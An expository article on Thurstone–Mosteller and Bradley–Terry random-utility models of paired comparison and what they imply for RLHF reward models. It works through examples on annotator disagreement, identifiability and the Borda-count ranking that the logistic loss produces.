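# Random utility and Thurstone–Mosteller choice models in reward learning from human feedback

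## How did Thurstone and Mosteller turn inconsistent comparisons into a scale?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly language models, on people's judgments of their outputs. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a separate reward model to these choices, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. They then train the original system to produce higher-scoring responses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that pairwise comparisons remain common because they are simple and suit probabilistic models of choice. It also warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree about the same pair.

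Suppose 69 of 100 annotators prefer response A to response B, 69 prefer B to C, and 80 prefer A to C. To turn these counts into three scores, a developer needs a rule that relates the gap between two scores to the share of people who pick the higher-scoring response. Developers of reward models usually use the rule from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, as Nathan Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, had published a very similar rule in 1927, and the Harvard statistician Frederick Mosteller reworked it in 1951.

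Thurstone and Mosteller both used the inconsistency to measure how far apart items are. If everyone preferred A to B and B to C on every occasion, we would know the order of the items but not the distances between them. Mosteller (1951) pointed out in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons* that the lower-ranked item has to win some of the time for the data to support more than a ranking.

### The law of comparative judgment

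In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone had in mind specimens such as lifted weights, shades of gray, handwriting samples and children's drawings. Each specimen sets off a reaction in the observer, which Thurstone called the discriminal process without saying whether it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. Because this reaction varies, the same handwriting may seem a little better on one occasion than on another, and an observer shown the same pair twice may reverse the verdict. The most frequent reaction to a specimen marks its scale value, S. The standard deviation of the reactions is its discriminal dispersion, σ, which is larger for more ambiguous specimens.

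In a comparison the observer has two reactions, a and b, and picks the specimen with the higher one. The difference a − b has the mean S₁ − S₂. Its variance is σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂, where r is the correlation between the two reactions' deviations within one judgment. If the reactions follow a normal distribution, their difference does too, and the proportion of judgments in favor of specimen 1 equals the area of that curve above zero. Working backwards from the proportion to the distance gives the law:

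S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ is the normal deviate of the observed proportion, the point on a standard normal curve that has that proportion of the area to its left. An even split has a deviate of 0, so the two specimens have the same scale value. A 69% majority has a deviate of 0.50, an 84% majority about 1, and a 98% majority about 2. Going from 84% to 98% therefore covers about twice the distance of going from 50% to 69%, although the gain in votes is smaller.

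Because the psychological scale has no built-in spacing, Thurstone proposed to space it so that a single observer's reactions to a specimen follow a normal curve. He therefore insisted that normality was not an assumption in the single-observer case. The proposal can still be tested, because the same spacing has to make the reactions to every specimen normal. Thurstone reported that a rectangular distribution led to gross discrepancies with experimental data, but he had no proof that the normal curve did better than every alternative. He thought such a proof might be the most fundamental discovery yet made in psychological measurement. Mosteller regarded normality as mostly a computational device.

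### Five cases

The full law contains more unknown quantities than an experiment can estimate. Thurstone listed five versions, each easier to use than the one before but dependent on more assumptions.

| Case | What it assumes | Form of the law |
|---|---|---|
| I | One observer judges every pair many times; the correlation r is the same for all pairs | S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) |
| II | Many observers judge each pair once; reactions to each item are normal across the group | As in Case I |
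| III | In addition, r = 0 | S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂²) |
| IV | In addition, the dispersions differ only a little | S₁ − S₂ = 0.707 x₁₂ (σ₁ + σ₂) |
| V | In addition, all dispersions are equal, and their common value is the unit | S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂ |

Case I holds the correlation r constant across pairs because there would otherwise be more unknowns than equations. With n specimens there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the proportion observed for each pair gives one equation. If each pair had its own correlation, there would be as many correlations as equations, and the scale values and dispersions would still have to be estimated. More judgments would make each proportion more precise but would not add equations. With r constant, the unknowns are r, n − 1 scale values and n − 1 dispersions, since one scale value is fixed as the origin and one dispersion as the unit. That makes 2n − 1 unknowns.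 Four specimens give six equations for seven unknowns, and five give ten equations for nine, so Case I requires at least five specimens.

Thurstone defended Case III's assumption that r is zero by naming two effects that move the correlation in opposite directions. An observer in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, which makes the correlation positive. Contrast lowers it, because a very fine specimen makes its neighbor look worse. Thurstone judged contrast to be slight for complicated things like handwriting and took zero as a fair approximation. Case IV then replaces the square root with a straight-line approximation, which made the equations easier to solve by hand. It has 2n − 2 unknowns and needs four specimens.

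Case V leaves only the n − 1 distances to estimate. The factor 1.4142 is √2, the standard deviation of the difference between two independent reactions that each have a standard deviation of 1. Many later writers drop it by using the standard deviation of the difference as the unit. *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) describes both conventions. Switching between them rescales all the scores without changing any prediction. The zero point is also arbitrary, as it is in reward models. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that pairwise data can determine only differences between rewards.

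Thurstone recommended Case V for coarse work only, warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test, and expected Case IV to prove the most useful. Case V nevertheless became the standard version and is now often called the Thurstone–Mosteller model. More recently, *Utility Engineering* (2025) fits a Thurstonian model with normally distributed utilities to the choices that language models make between outcomes. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does the same with 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts and fixes every dispersion at 1, which is effectively Case V.

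### From one observer to a group

The step from Case I to Case II matters most for reward models, because RLHF data come from many annotators, most of whom see a given pair once. Case II applies the same equation to a group instead of a single observer. For a single observer, the scale is defined so that perceptions of a specimen are normally distributed. Case II then assumes that a whole group's perceptions are also normal on that scale, which may be false. Thurstone thought this assumption was probably safe for lifted weights but less certain for handwriting or English composition. He considered it safe unless the group was "split in some curious way", with some judges biased toward a certain feature of the handwriting and others against it.

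The psychometrician Andrich (2002), in *Comparisons vs. Preferences*, used cups of coffee to draw a distinction that helps explain why comparing handwriting should be riskier than comparing weights. When people are asked which of two cups is sweeter, they report on the coffee, and nearly everyone should find the same cup sweeter. When they are asked which cup they prefer, they choose the one closer to their own ideal, and those ideals differ. An annotator judging which AI response is better may be doing either. Picking the response with fewer factual errors resembles judging sweetness, while picking the warmer or shorter one depends on what that annotator likes.

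In 1928, Thurstone deliberately tested the assumption under difficult conditions. For *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he asked 239 Chicago undergraduates which of two nationalities or groups they would rather associate with, for all 210 pairs of 21 groups. He left the sample as mixed in religion and family origin as the student body, and doubted that its attitudes were normally distributed. Case V still reproduced the observed proportions with an average error of 0.03. Some of that error was ordinary instability in the answers, since the proportions for 21 pairs that appeared twice on the form differed by 0.019 on average between the first and second appearance.

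The worst fit, an average error of 0.06, was for attitudes toward Jews. Fifteen percent of the students were Jewish and prejudice against Jews was common among the others, so Thurstone suspected that this item had a wider dispersion, or a distribution that "might even be bimodal". This was nearly the kind of split group described in the 1927 warning. The split appeared as three extra percentage points of error on one of the 21 items, and Thurstone called the overall agreement very satisfactory.

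### Mosteller's version of Case V

In his first paper of 1951, Mosteller showed that Case V does not require reactions to different items to be uncorrelated, as its users had assumed. It is enough that all items have the same dispersion σ and all pairs the same correlation ρ. The variance of the difference between any two reactions is then 2σ²(1 − ρ). Because this variance is the same for every pair, it only sets the unit of the scale, and Mosteller made it equal to 1. The weaker assumption is considerably more realistic. Mosteller could easily imagine attitude items with nearly equal correlations, such as 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42, but found it hard to imagine a set in which every correlation was zero. If an annotator feels generous toward everything on a given day, for example, their reactions to A and B rise by the same amount, which cancels when they compare the two.

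Mosteller also showed that the averaging psychologists already used to compute scores is a least-squares fit. Real proportions contain sampling error, so the distances they imply do not add up. The deviate for A against C, for example, will not equal the deviate for A against B plus the deviate for B against C. Writing D for the observed deviates, Mosteller looked for the scores S that minimize the sum of [Dᵢⱼ − (Sᵢ − Sⱼ)]² over all pairs. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that, if the scores average zero, each item's score is the mean of its deviates against all the items, with a zero entered for the item against itself.

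For the three responses from the beginning of this section, the proportions 0.69, 0.69 and 0.80 have deviates of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.84. Response A's deviates are 0, 0.50 and 0.84, which average to a score of about 0.45. B's are −0.50, 0 and 0.50, which average to 0. C's score is about −0.45.

| Pair | Observed proportion | Observed deviate | Fitted deviate | Fitted proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
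| A over B | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| B over C | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| A over C | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

If Case V had held exactly, two steps of 0.50 would have put A one unit above C, and 84% of annotators would have preferred A to C, but only 80% did. The least-squares solution spreads the mismatch evenly, shrinking each of the short distances by 0.05 and stretching the long one by the same amount.

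Averaging fails when all or nearly all judges prefer the same option in a pair. A unanimous vote has an infinite deviate, and a nearly unanimous one has a large, unreliable deviate that dominates the average. Thurstone excluded proportions above 0.97 or below 0.03, and Mosteller described a similar cutoff at a deviate of about 2. Tsukida and Gupta object that excluding these pairs discards evidence that one option is strongly preferred. They recommend maximum likelihood instead, which chooses the scores that make the observed counts most probable. Developers fit reward models on the same principle.

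In Part II of *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons* (1951), Mosteller examined what happens when one item's dispersion differs from the others'. An AI response that strikes annotators very differently from one occasion to the next might be such an item. He found that the other items keep their proper spacing and only the aberrant one is misplaced. An unusually wide dispersion multiplies every deviate involving that item by some factor c below 1. With n items, the distance between the average deviates of any two other items is then multiplied by (n − 1 + c)/n. This factor is the same for every such pair, so their relative positions don't change. The aberrant item's own deviates all shrink by c, which pulls it toward the middle of the scale. A divisive response can therefore get a middling score even if its mean lies well above or below the rest.

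### Testing the fit

Part III of the *Remarks* (Mosteller, 1951) supplies the experimental test that Thurstone had asked for. It converts each observed and each fitted proportion p into an angle, θ = arcsin √p in degrees, because the sampling variance of that angle is about 821/n whatever the true proportion, n being the number of judgments per pair. The test statistic is

χ² = n Σ(θ″ − θ′)² / 821

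where θ″ comes from the fitted proportion and θ′ from the observed one. With k items it has (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 degrees of freedom. Two items have none, since any single proportion fits perfectly.

For A, B and C there is one degree of freedom, the three angles are each off by about one degree, and χ² is roughly 0.0041n, where n is the number of judgments per pair. With 100 judgments per pair the statistic is 0.41, far below the 3.84 needed to reject the model at the usual 5% level. Reaching 3.84 at these proportions would take about 930 judgments per pair. Mosteller's own calculation for three closely spaced items shows a similar lack of power. With 48 judgments per pair, the chance of rejecting the model rises only from 5% to 16% when one true proportion differs by 0.125 from its consistent value.

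The test also detects some violations of the model's assumptions much better than others. It is best at detecting when items differ along more than one dimension, because the distances between them then fail to add up. It hardly detects departures from normality, and it can miss unequal dispersions, particularly when the one item with a different dispersion lies near the middle of the scale. Mosteller called the problem "hopeless" if every pair may have its own correlation, because the unknowns then outnumber the entries in the table, as Thurstone's count had already shown.

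Mosteller's main illustration was the 1948 American League baseball season, with eight clubs as the items and 22 games between each pair as the judgments. Case V fitted well, with a χ² of 14.78, and in other baseball data it usually fitted too well. Mosteller relayed a possible reason, which is that a club's chance of winning may depend on the ground. A club that wins 25% of its games at one ground and 75% at the other wins half overall, but its number of wins in n games has a variance of 3n/16, compared with n/4 for a club with an even chance in every game. Pooling games from both grounds into one proportion could therefore make the model appear to fit better than it did.

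Differences between people can have the same effect. Bock (1958) showed in *Remarks on the Test of Significance for the Method of Paired Comparisons* that when individuals differ in their preferences, the sampling errors in the proportions are correlated, because an unusual sample of judges shifts many proportions together. Mosteller's test ignores this correlation, so it tends to accept Case V when it should not. A good fit therefore deserves less trust when annotators have differing tastes.

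### One wavering judge or many steady ones

Even a perfect fit would not show whether the dispersions describe variation within one person or differences between people. Suppose one annotator compares A with B a hundred times, has a fresh reaction to each response every time, and picks A 69 times. Now suppose a hundred annotators compare the pair once each. Each has a fixed opinion of both responses, but opinions vary from person to person along a normal curve, and again 69 pick A. If the spreads match, the two situations produce the same proportions for every pair, so the scores and Mosteller's fitted table are also the same.

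Asking the same people again would show whether a 69–31 split comes from wavering or from fixed differences of opinion. If everyone wavered with those same odds, a person's two answers would agree 57% of the time (0.69² + 0.31²), compared with 100% if opinions were fixed. Actual annotators seem to fall in between. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of AI responses to their own queries, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where the first preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight. The sample is small, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each annotator has a settled ranking.

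Modern versions of Thurstone's model have separate terms for variation between judges and variation within a judge. In *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data* (2005), Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt let the utilities t vary from judge to judge and add an error e for inconsistency within a judge, so a comparison of items i and k depends on the sign of tᵢ − tₖ + e. The variance of that sum is the variance of tᵢ − tₖ between judges plus the variance of e. A table of proportions depends on these two variances only through their total, so any split that leaves each pair's total unchanged fits equally well.

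More detailed data do not remove every ambiguity. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt fitted Case V to complete rankings of four career areas by 57 Spanish psychology students. They then used a rule that the statistician Rung-Ching Tsai published in 2003 to derive a second model with exactly the same fit. The students' utilities for the four areas are uncorrelated and have equal variances in Case V, but in the second model they are correlated and their variances range from 1.6 to 3.2. The variance of the difference between any two areas' utilities is 2 in Case V and 4 in the second model, which is only a change of unit.

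Still, rankings and repeated answers carry information about individuals that is lost when an analyst adds everyone's votes together. Tsai and Böckenholt note in *Two-level linear paired comparison models* that although paired comparisons had been used in many applications since 1927, researchers had only recently noticed that they can also show how people differ in their judgments.

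## How do random utility models connect Thurstone to Bradley–Terry and to reward models?

Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model are both random utility models. In a model of this kind every option i has a fixed value Vᵢ and a random term εᵢ, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total:

Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ

In Thurstone's terms, Vᵢ is the scale value and the standard deviation of εᵢ is the discriminal dispersion. With two options, i wins when εⱼ − εᵢ is less than Vᵢ − Vⱼ. The probability of this is F(Vᵢ − Vⱼ), where F is the cumulative distribution function of εⱼ − εᵢ. A normal F gives Thurstone's model and a logistic F gives Bradley–Terry (Cattelan, 2012, *Models for Paired Comparison Data*).

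### From noise to choice probabilities

If the random terms are independent and normal with standard deviation s, their difference is normal with standard deviation s√2, and

P(i over j) = Φ((Vᵢ − Vⱼ) / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. This is Case V again, solved for the proportion instead of the distance.

Bradley–Terry follows from a different kind of noise, the Gumbel distribution. A standard Gumbel term falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Its curve has one peak and a longer tail on the right, so an option is occasionally far more attractive than usual but seldom far less. Write d for Vᵢ − Vⱼ, and suppose that εᵢ happens to equal x. Option i then wins if εⱼ is below x + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−x)·e^(−d)). The next step is to average this over all values of x, weighting each by the Gumbel density e^(−x)·exp(−e^(−x)).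 Substituting t = e^(−x) turns the average into a simple integral from zero to infinity:

P(i over j) = ∫ exp(−t(1 + e^(−d))) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = σ(Vᵢ − Vⱼ)

From here on, σ stands for this logistic function. Substituting πᵢ for e^(Vᵢ) gives the more familiar form of Bradley–Terry, πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). With more than two options, each extra option adds a term to the bracket in the integral, so the probability of choosing i becomes πᵢ divided by the sum of all the π's.

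*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) credits Thompson and Singh (1967) with a psychological account that can lead to either distribution. They supposed that a sensation results from many small stimuli. The sensation is approximately normal if it is the average of the stimuli, and often has a Gumbel distribution if it is the largest of them. On this account, an annotator who weighs everything in a response would be closer to Thurstone's model, and one who reacts to its most striking feature would be closer to Bradley–Terry.

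### Luce, Marschak and McFadden

Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley–Terry formula for chess in the 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, but neither derivation used Gumbel noise. The connection emerged after the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a condition on choice probabilities in 1959, without assuming anything about hidden reactions. Suppose people choosing among three responses pick A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. If C is withdrawn, Luce's axiom, known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), requires A and B to keep their ratio of 5 to 3, so A should win 62.5% of the time. Luce proved that choice probabilities satisfy the axiom exactly when every option has a positive number πᵢ and is chosen with probability proportional to it. For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

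For pairs, the axiom means that odds multiply. If 69% prefer A to B, the odds are 2.23 to 1. If the odds for B over C are the same, the odds for A over C must be 2.23², or 4.95 to 1, so 83.2% must prefer A to C.

Jacob Marschak brought Thurstone's and Luce's ideas into economics in 1960. He treated Thurstone's reactions as utilities and extended the comparison of two stimuli to a choice among any number of options. He and Block proved that every set of probabilities that obeys Luce's axiom can be generated by some random utility model. According to McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), their proof was non-constructive because it showed that suitable noise exists without identifying it. Holman and Marley then found that independent Gumbel noise works.

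The economist Daniel McFadden proved a converse in the early 1970s. If the random terms are independent, all have the same distribution and produce choices that satisfy IIA, that distribution must be Gumbel. (McFadden called it the Weibull, a name now usually given to a different distribution.) McFadden also made Vᵢ a function of measured attributes, such as the cost and duration of a journey, and estimated the weight of each attribute from people's choices. The resulting model, called conditional logit, can predict choices among options that nobody has yet been offered, because it computes values from attributes. A reward model works the same way, but uses a neural network that reads the prompt and response instead of a weighted sum.

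McFadden, who founded the modern form of the model, had disagreement between people in mind from the start, and regarded the random term as more than error. In the 2000 Nobel lecture, McFadden recalled first picturing a bureaucracy whose members had different tastes. The random term could then combine variation between people, variation within one person, and attributes that the chooser knows about but the observer cannot see. In the 1976 survey, McFadden explained that this flexibility suited economists because here too one wavering judge is formally equivalent to many steady ones, and the second description is compatible with the classical theory of rational choice.

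A random utility model need not assume a particular noise distribution. McFadden describes the most general version for three options, in which each person has one of the six possible rankings and the only unknowns are the shares of people with each ranking. Five of these shares are free to vary, since all six must add up to one, but pairwise comparisons give only three numbers, which isn't enough to determine them. In the running example, 69% of annotators prefer A to B, 69% prefer B to C and 80% prefer A to C, so the share who rank A first, B second and C third could be anything from 38% to 58%.

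### Red buses and blue buses

The standard objection to IIA uses an example in which commuters are evenly split between driving and taking a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. IIA keeps the ratio of drivers to red-bus riders at 1 to 1, and the two buses are equally attractive, so the model predicts that a third of the commuters will choose each option. In reality, about half would still drive and a quarter would take each bus.

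McFadden's survey makes the same point with a pony and two bicycles, and credits the original criticism to Gérard Debreu (1960). It also explains that replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise would not help, because any model that assigns one average value to each option and ignores similarity between options has the same basic defect. If three options have equal value and independent, identically distributed noise, each is chosen a third of the time by symmetry, whatever the distribution.

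Similarity also matters when annotators compare only two responses at a time, as they usually do in RLHF. Suppose annotators are evenly split between a concise response A and a detailed response C. Response B is A with a spelling mistake corrected, and 95% prefer it to A. Bradley–Terry and Case V both predict that 95% will also prefer B to C. But correcting a spelling mistake gives annotators who want detail little reason to switch to the concise response, so the true figure should be only slightly above 50%, and neither model can fit all three proportions with one score per response.

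Thurstone's full law can handle the example because it allows the reactions to A and B to be highly correlated. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, brought such correlations into economics with a normal-noise model that they could estimate in practice. They called IIA "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and attributed the popularity of conditional logit to its computational simplicity. Choices among three or more options can help estimate these correlations.

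### What pairs cannot reveal about the noise

McFadden's proof that the noise must be Gumbel relies on choices among more than two options. The psychologist John Yellott worked out what happens without such choices in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977). He considered models whose random terms are independent and share one distribution, and asked when two different distributions would be impossible to tell apart.

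For pairs, only the distribution of the difference εⱼ − εᵢ matters, and Bradley–Terry requires it to be logistic. Gumbel noise meets this requirement, but so does its mirror image, which has the long tail on the left. Some distributions that resemble neither also meet it, including one that Laha constructed in 1964. When people also choose among three options, only the Gumbel distribution reproduces Luce's axiom.

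For example, consider three responses, A, B and C, with scores 0.80 apart and A highest. Under Bradley–Terry, A beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C equally often. Gumbel noise and its mirror image predict the same proportions for every pair. But if annotators pick the best of all three, A wins 61% of the time with Gumbel noise and 64% with the mirror image, while C wins 12% and 8% of the time, respectively.

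The gap widens as the number of options grows. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (Carson, Sun and Sun, 2024) gives the example of a shop with five pairs of running shoes. Replacing Gumbel noise with its mirror image lowers the least attractive pair's share of sales from 7.6% to 3.2% and raises the most attractive pair's share from 43.7% to 52.7%. In all six datasets the paper took from econometrics textbooks and well-known papers, the mirror image fitted better than the usual Gumbel. The mirror-image model also violates IIA although its random terms are independent, so independence alone does not explain why conditional logit satisfies IIA.

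Case V is an exception to this ambiguity. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that the difference between two independent random variables can be normal only if both variables are normal. A perfect fit to Case V for all possible pairs would therefore imply normal noise, which Thurstone had assumed in 1927. This inference requires the random terms to be independent. A mood that raises the utility of every option equally cancels out when options are compared, as in Mosteller's version of Case V, and Yellott pointed out that such a shared term can have any distribution.

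Pairwise comparisons therefore cannot establish the noise assumptions behind Bradley–Terry. The logistic curve can fit the votes well without providing evidence that annotators' reactions follow a Gumbel distribution or vary independently.

### Normal or logistic

Pairwise data can in principle distinguish a normal difference from a logistic one, but in practice the fitted models are usually very similar, as Hamilton and colleagues note. Luce had already printed a table of nearly identical predictions in 1959. Suppose A beats B and B beats C by the same majority. The two models then predict the following numbers of votes for C over A:

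| Majority for A over B and for B over C | Votes for C over A per 10,000, normal | Votes for C over A per 10,000, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 1,607 | 1,679 |
| 80% | 462 | 588 |
| 90% | 52 | 122 |
| 99% | 0.016 | 1.02 |

In the first row, A beats C with probability 0.839 under the normal model and 0.832 under Bradley–Terry. Even if the two 69% majorities were known exactly, it would take about 20,000 judgments of A against C to tell these predictions apart reliably. In the last row, C beats A about once in 10,000 comparisons under Bradley–Terry but less than twice in a million under the normal model, a difference of a factor of about 60.

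Such rare events matter because annotators sometimes misread a response or click the wrong button. Maximum likelihood penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each vote. Both models give a vote for C in the last row a probability near zero, so the penalty for that one vote is 9.2 under Bradley–Terry and 13.3 under the normal model. At large gaps, the Bradley–Terry penalty grows in proportion to the gap and the normal penalty in proportion to its square, so a few careless votes can distort a normal model more.

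### The reward-model loss

To train a reward model, developers apply the Bradley–Terry formula to a prompt x and two responses. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from random utility with Gumbel noise, treating the prompt as the situation and the possible responses as the options. If r(x, y) is the score of response y, the model's penalty for one comparison is

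loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Training adjusts the network to make the average of this loss over all comparisons as small as possible, as maximum likelihood requires.

When 69 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.69, which means a score gap r(A) − r(B) of 0.80. The loss there is 0.62, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives every pair even odds. It cannot go lower because the annotators disagree and a single gap has to fit all their votes. If the pair had received only one vote, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and with a separate free score for each response the gap would grow without limit. A reward model computes all its scores with one shared network, so votes on other responses help limit the gap.

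*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) brought this approach to deep reinforcement learning. People watched pairs of short video clips of simulated robots or Atari games and chose the better one. A network predicted the reward at each moment of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum of those rewards. The difference between the two clips' scores went into the logistic formula. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that a person responds at random, because people make some mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. This changes the probability of a preference from σ to 0.9σ + 0.05, which stays between 5% and 95%. The penalty for the careless vote for C would then be 3.0 instead of 9.2.

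Later work on language models used both choices among several options and choices between two. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four responses and fitted the scores with what is in effect McFadden's conditional logit. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank between four and nine responses, then split each ranking into pairs and used the pairwise loss. Because that loss handles each pair separately, it ignores what the rankings show about how people choose among three or more options, which is the information Yellott's theorem requires.

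The pairwise loss was still standard in 2026, when Zeng and colleagues described the logit model as heavily used for learning rewards. Direct preference optimization, a 2023 method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses the same formula. The plain loss has no separate allowance for mistakes, such as the 10% used in 2017, so the logistic curve has to account for them along with all other differences among annotators.

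### What a score does not reveal

The loss depends only on score differences, so the zero point is arbitrary, as it is on Thurstone's scale. Cattelan points out that two people can give identical answers to every comparison even if one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all. Similarly, the scores from a reward model trained only on comparisons don't indicate whether both responses to a prompt are good or both are bad. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalized their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation.

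In RLHF, the origin is missing separately for each prompt. Cattelan explains that an analyst can place the items from two comparison studies on one scale only if the studies share at least one item. When annotators compare responses only within a prompt, each prompt is like a separate study, and adding a constant to all of its scores doesn't change the loss. According to Zeng and colleagues, fixing the reward of one reference response makes the solution unique. Without such a reference, a score of 3 on a medical question and a score of 1 on a request for a poem do not show that the medical answer is better. The shared network will usually relate the two scores in some way, but the votes do not determine how.

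The noise sets the unit in which values are measured. If the Gumbel terms have scale s instead of 1, the probability of preferring i to j is σ((Vᵢ − Vⱼ)/s). Doubling both s and every difference in value leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the data determine only the ratio of the differences to s. A large gap between two scores may therefore mean that one response is much better, or that it is only slightly better but everyone notices.

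Suppose 95% of annotators prefer a response with a spelling mistake corrected, while only 69% prefer one with a factual error removed, because the error is hard to spot. The reward model learns a reward gap of 2.94 for correcting the spelling and 0.80 for removing the factual error. In later training, the AI system would gain more than three times as much reward for the spelling correction, even if every annotator would consider the factual error more serious once it was pointed out.

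## What does a reward model learn when annotators want different things?

Annotators often want different things, whereas those in the spelling example differed only in what they noticed. A reward model trained on their pooled votes must still give each response a single score. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that pooling to some extent "invalidates the underlying motivation of the noise model", because that model describes one person who perceives utilities imprecisely. Thurstone had warned about split groups, and McFadden counted differences in taste as part of the random term, but neither point settles what the pooled scores measure.

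### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write the utility of response a as u(a, z), where the hidden context z is anything that affects an annotator's judgment but that the reward model does not receive as input. Given z, the annotator picks the response with the higher utility, or either one with equal probability if they tie. The developer never observes z, so the data show only p(a, b), the share of comparisons that a wins against b, averaged over all values of z.

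The Thurstone–Mosteller model is the special case in which z is a list of independent normal errors, one per response, and u(a, z) = μ(a) + z(a), where μ(a) is the value that all annotators share. z can also be the annotator's identity, in which case each annotator judges consistently but different annotators have different preferences. Or z can be the instruction an annotator was following. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and merging the two sets hides which standard applied to each pair.

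### Why the scores follow the Borda count

A response's Borda count is its average probability of being preferred to the other responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, whatever the hidden context is. The theorem assumes unlimited data, the same number of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each response any score.

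The reason lies in the slope of the loss. Suppose a share p of annotators prefer a to c, and the score gap r(a) − r(c) is d. The average loss for the pair is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)), and its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − p, the predicted share minus the observed one. At the optimum, no small change in r(a) can lower the total loss, so these differences must cancel across all of a's opponents:

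Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c), summing over every c other than a

Each response's predicted wins therefore equal its observed wins, even if the predictions for individual pairs are far off. If we add ½ to both sides, as if a had also been compared with itself, the left side becomes the sum of σ(r(a) − r(c)) over all responses c. This sum is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a response with more observed wins must have a higher score. Developers sometimes add a penalty on large scores (regularization). Predicted and observed wins then no longer match exactly, but the function is still increasing, so the ranking stays the same.

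The match with win counts holds only for the logistic loss. With a normal curve, maximum likelihood gives extra weight to the difference between a pair's observed and fitted win rates, and this weight grows with the gap between the two fitted scores. Mosteller's least-squares solution ranks items by their average normal deviate, which can produce a different order. Suppose a beats c 97% of the time, b beats c 90% of the time, and b beats a 55% of the time. Response b has more wins, 1.45 against 1.42, so Bradley–Terry puts it first. Mosteller's solution puts a first, with a score of 0.59 against 0.47 for b, because going from 90% to 97% is a large step on Thurstone's scale.

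### When the majority's favorite comes second

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses a, b, c and the other 40% rank them b, c, a. Response a beats each of the others 60 to 40. But b's win rates are 0.4 against a and 1.0 against c, for a total of 1.4, while a's total is only 1.2. The fitted scores are 0.31 for b, 0 for a and −1.24 for c.

| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
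|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 42% |
| a over c | 60% | 78% |
| b over c | 100% | 82% |

An AI system trained on these scores would learn to produce b, although most annotators prefer a. b is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of annotators rank a last. The effect of c is harder to defend, because every annotator considers c worse than b. Without c in the data, a would have scored 0.41 above b. Including c therefore changes which of the other two scores higher, even though Bradley–Terry assumes IIA.

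Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example with utilities. Response a has utility 10 for 60% of annotators and 0 for the rest, b has utility 3 for 90% and 1 for the others, and c has utility 2 for everyone. The mean utilities are 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c. A majority of annotators agrees with this order in every pair, but Bradley–Terry ranks b first.

### Mean utility and the Pell Grant

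In the paper's main example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. One question is whether the chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about a grant they cannot get, and 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning it then raises mean utility by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. But only 20% of users prefer the answer that mentions it, so the fitted score difference is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, and the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. The difference would still be −1.39 if the low-income students gained 1,000 units. With a normal curve instead of a logistic one, it would be −0.84 standard deviations, which is still negative.

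Borda counting replaces each annotator's utility for a response with the response's percentile in that annotator's ranking of all the responses, so strong feelings count only as far as they change the ranking. If annotators could report their utilities as numbers, fitting a model to those numbers by least squares would recover each response's mean utility across annotators.

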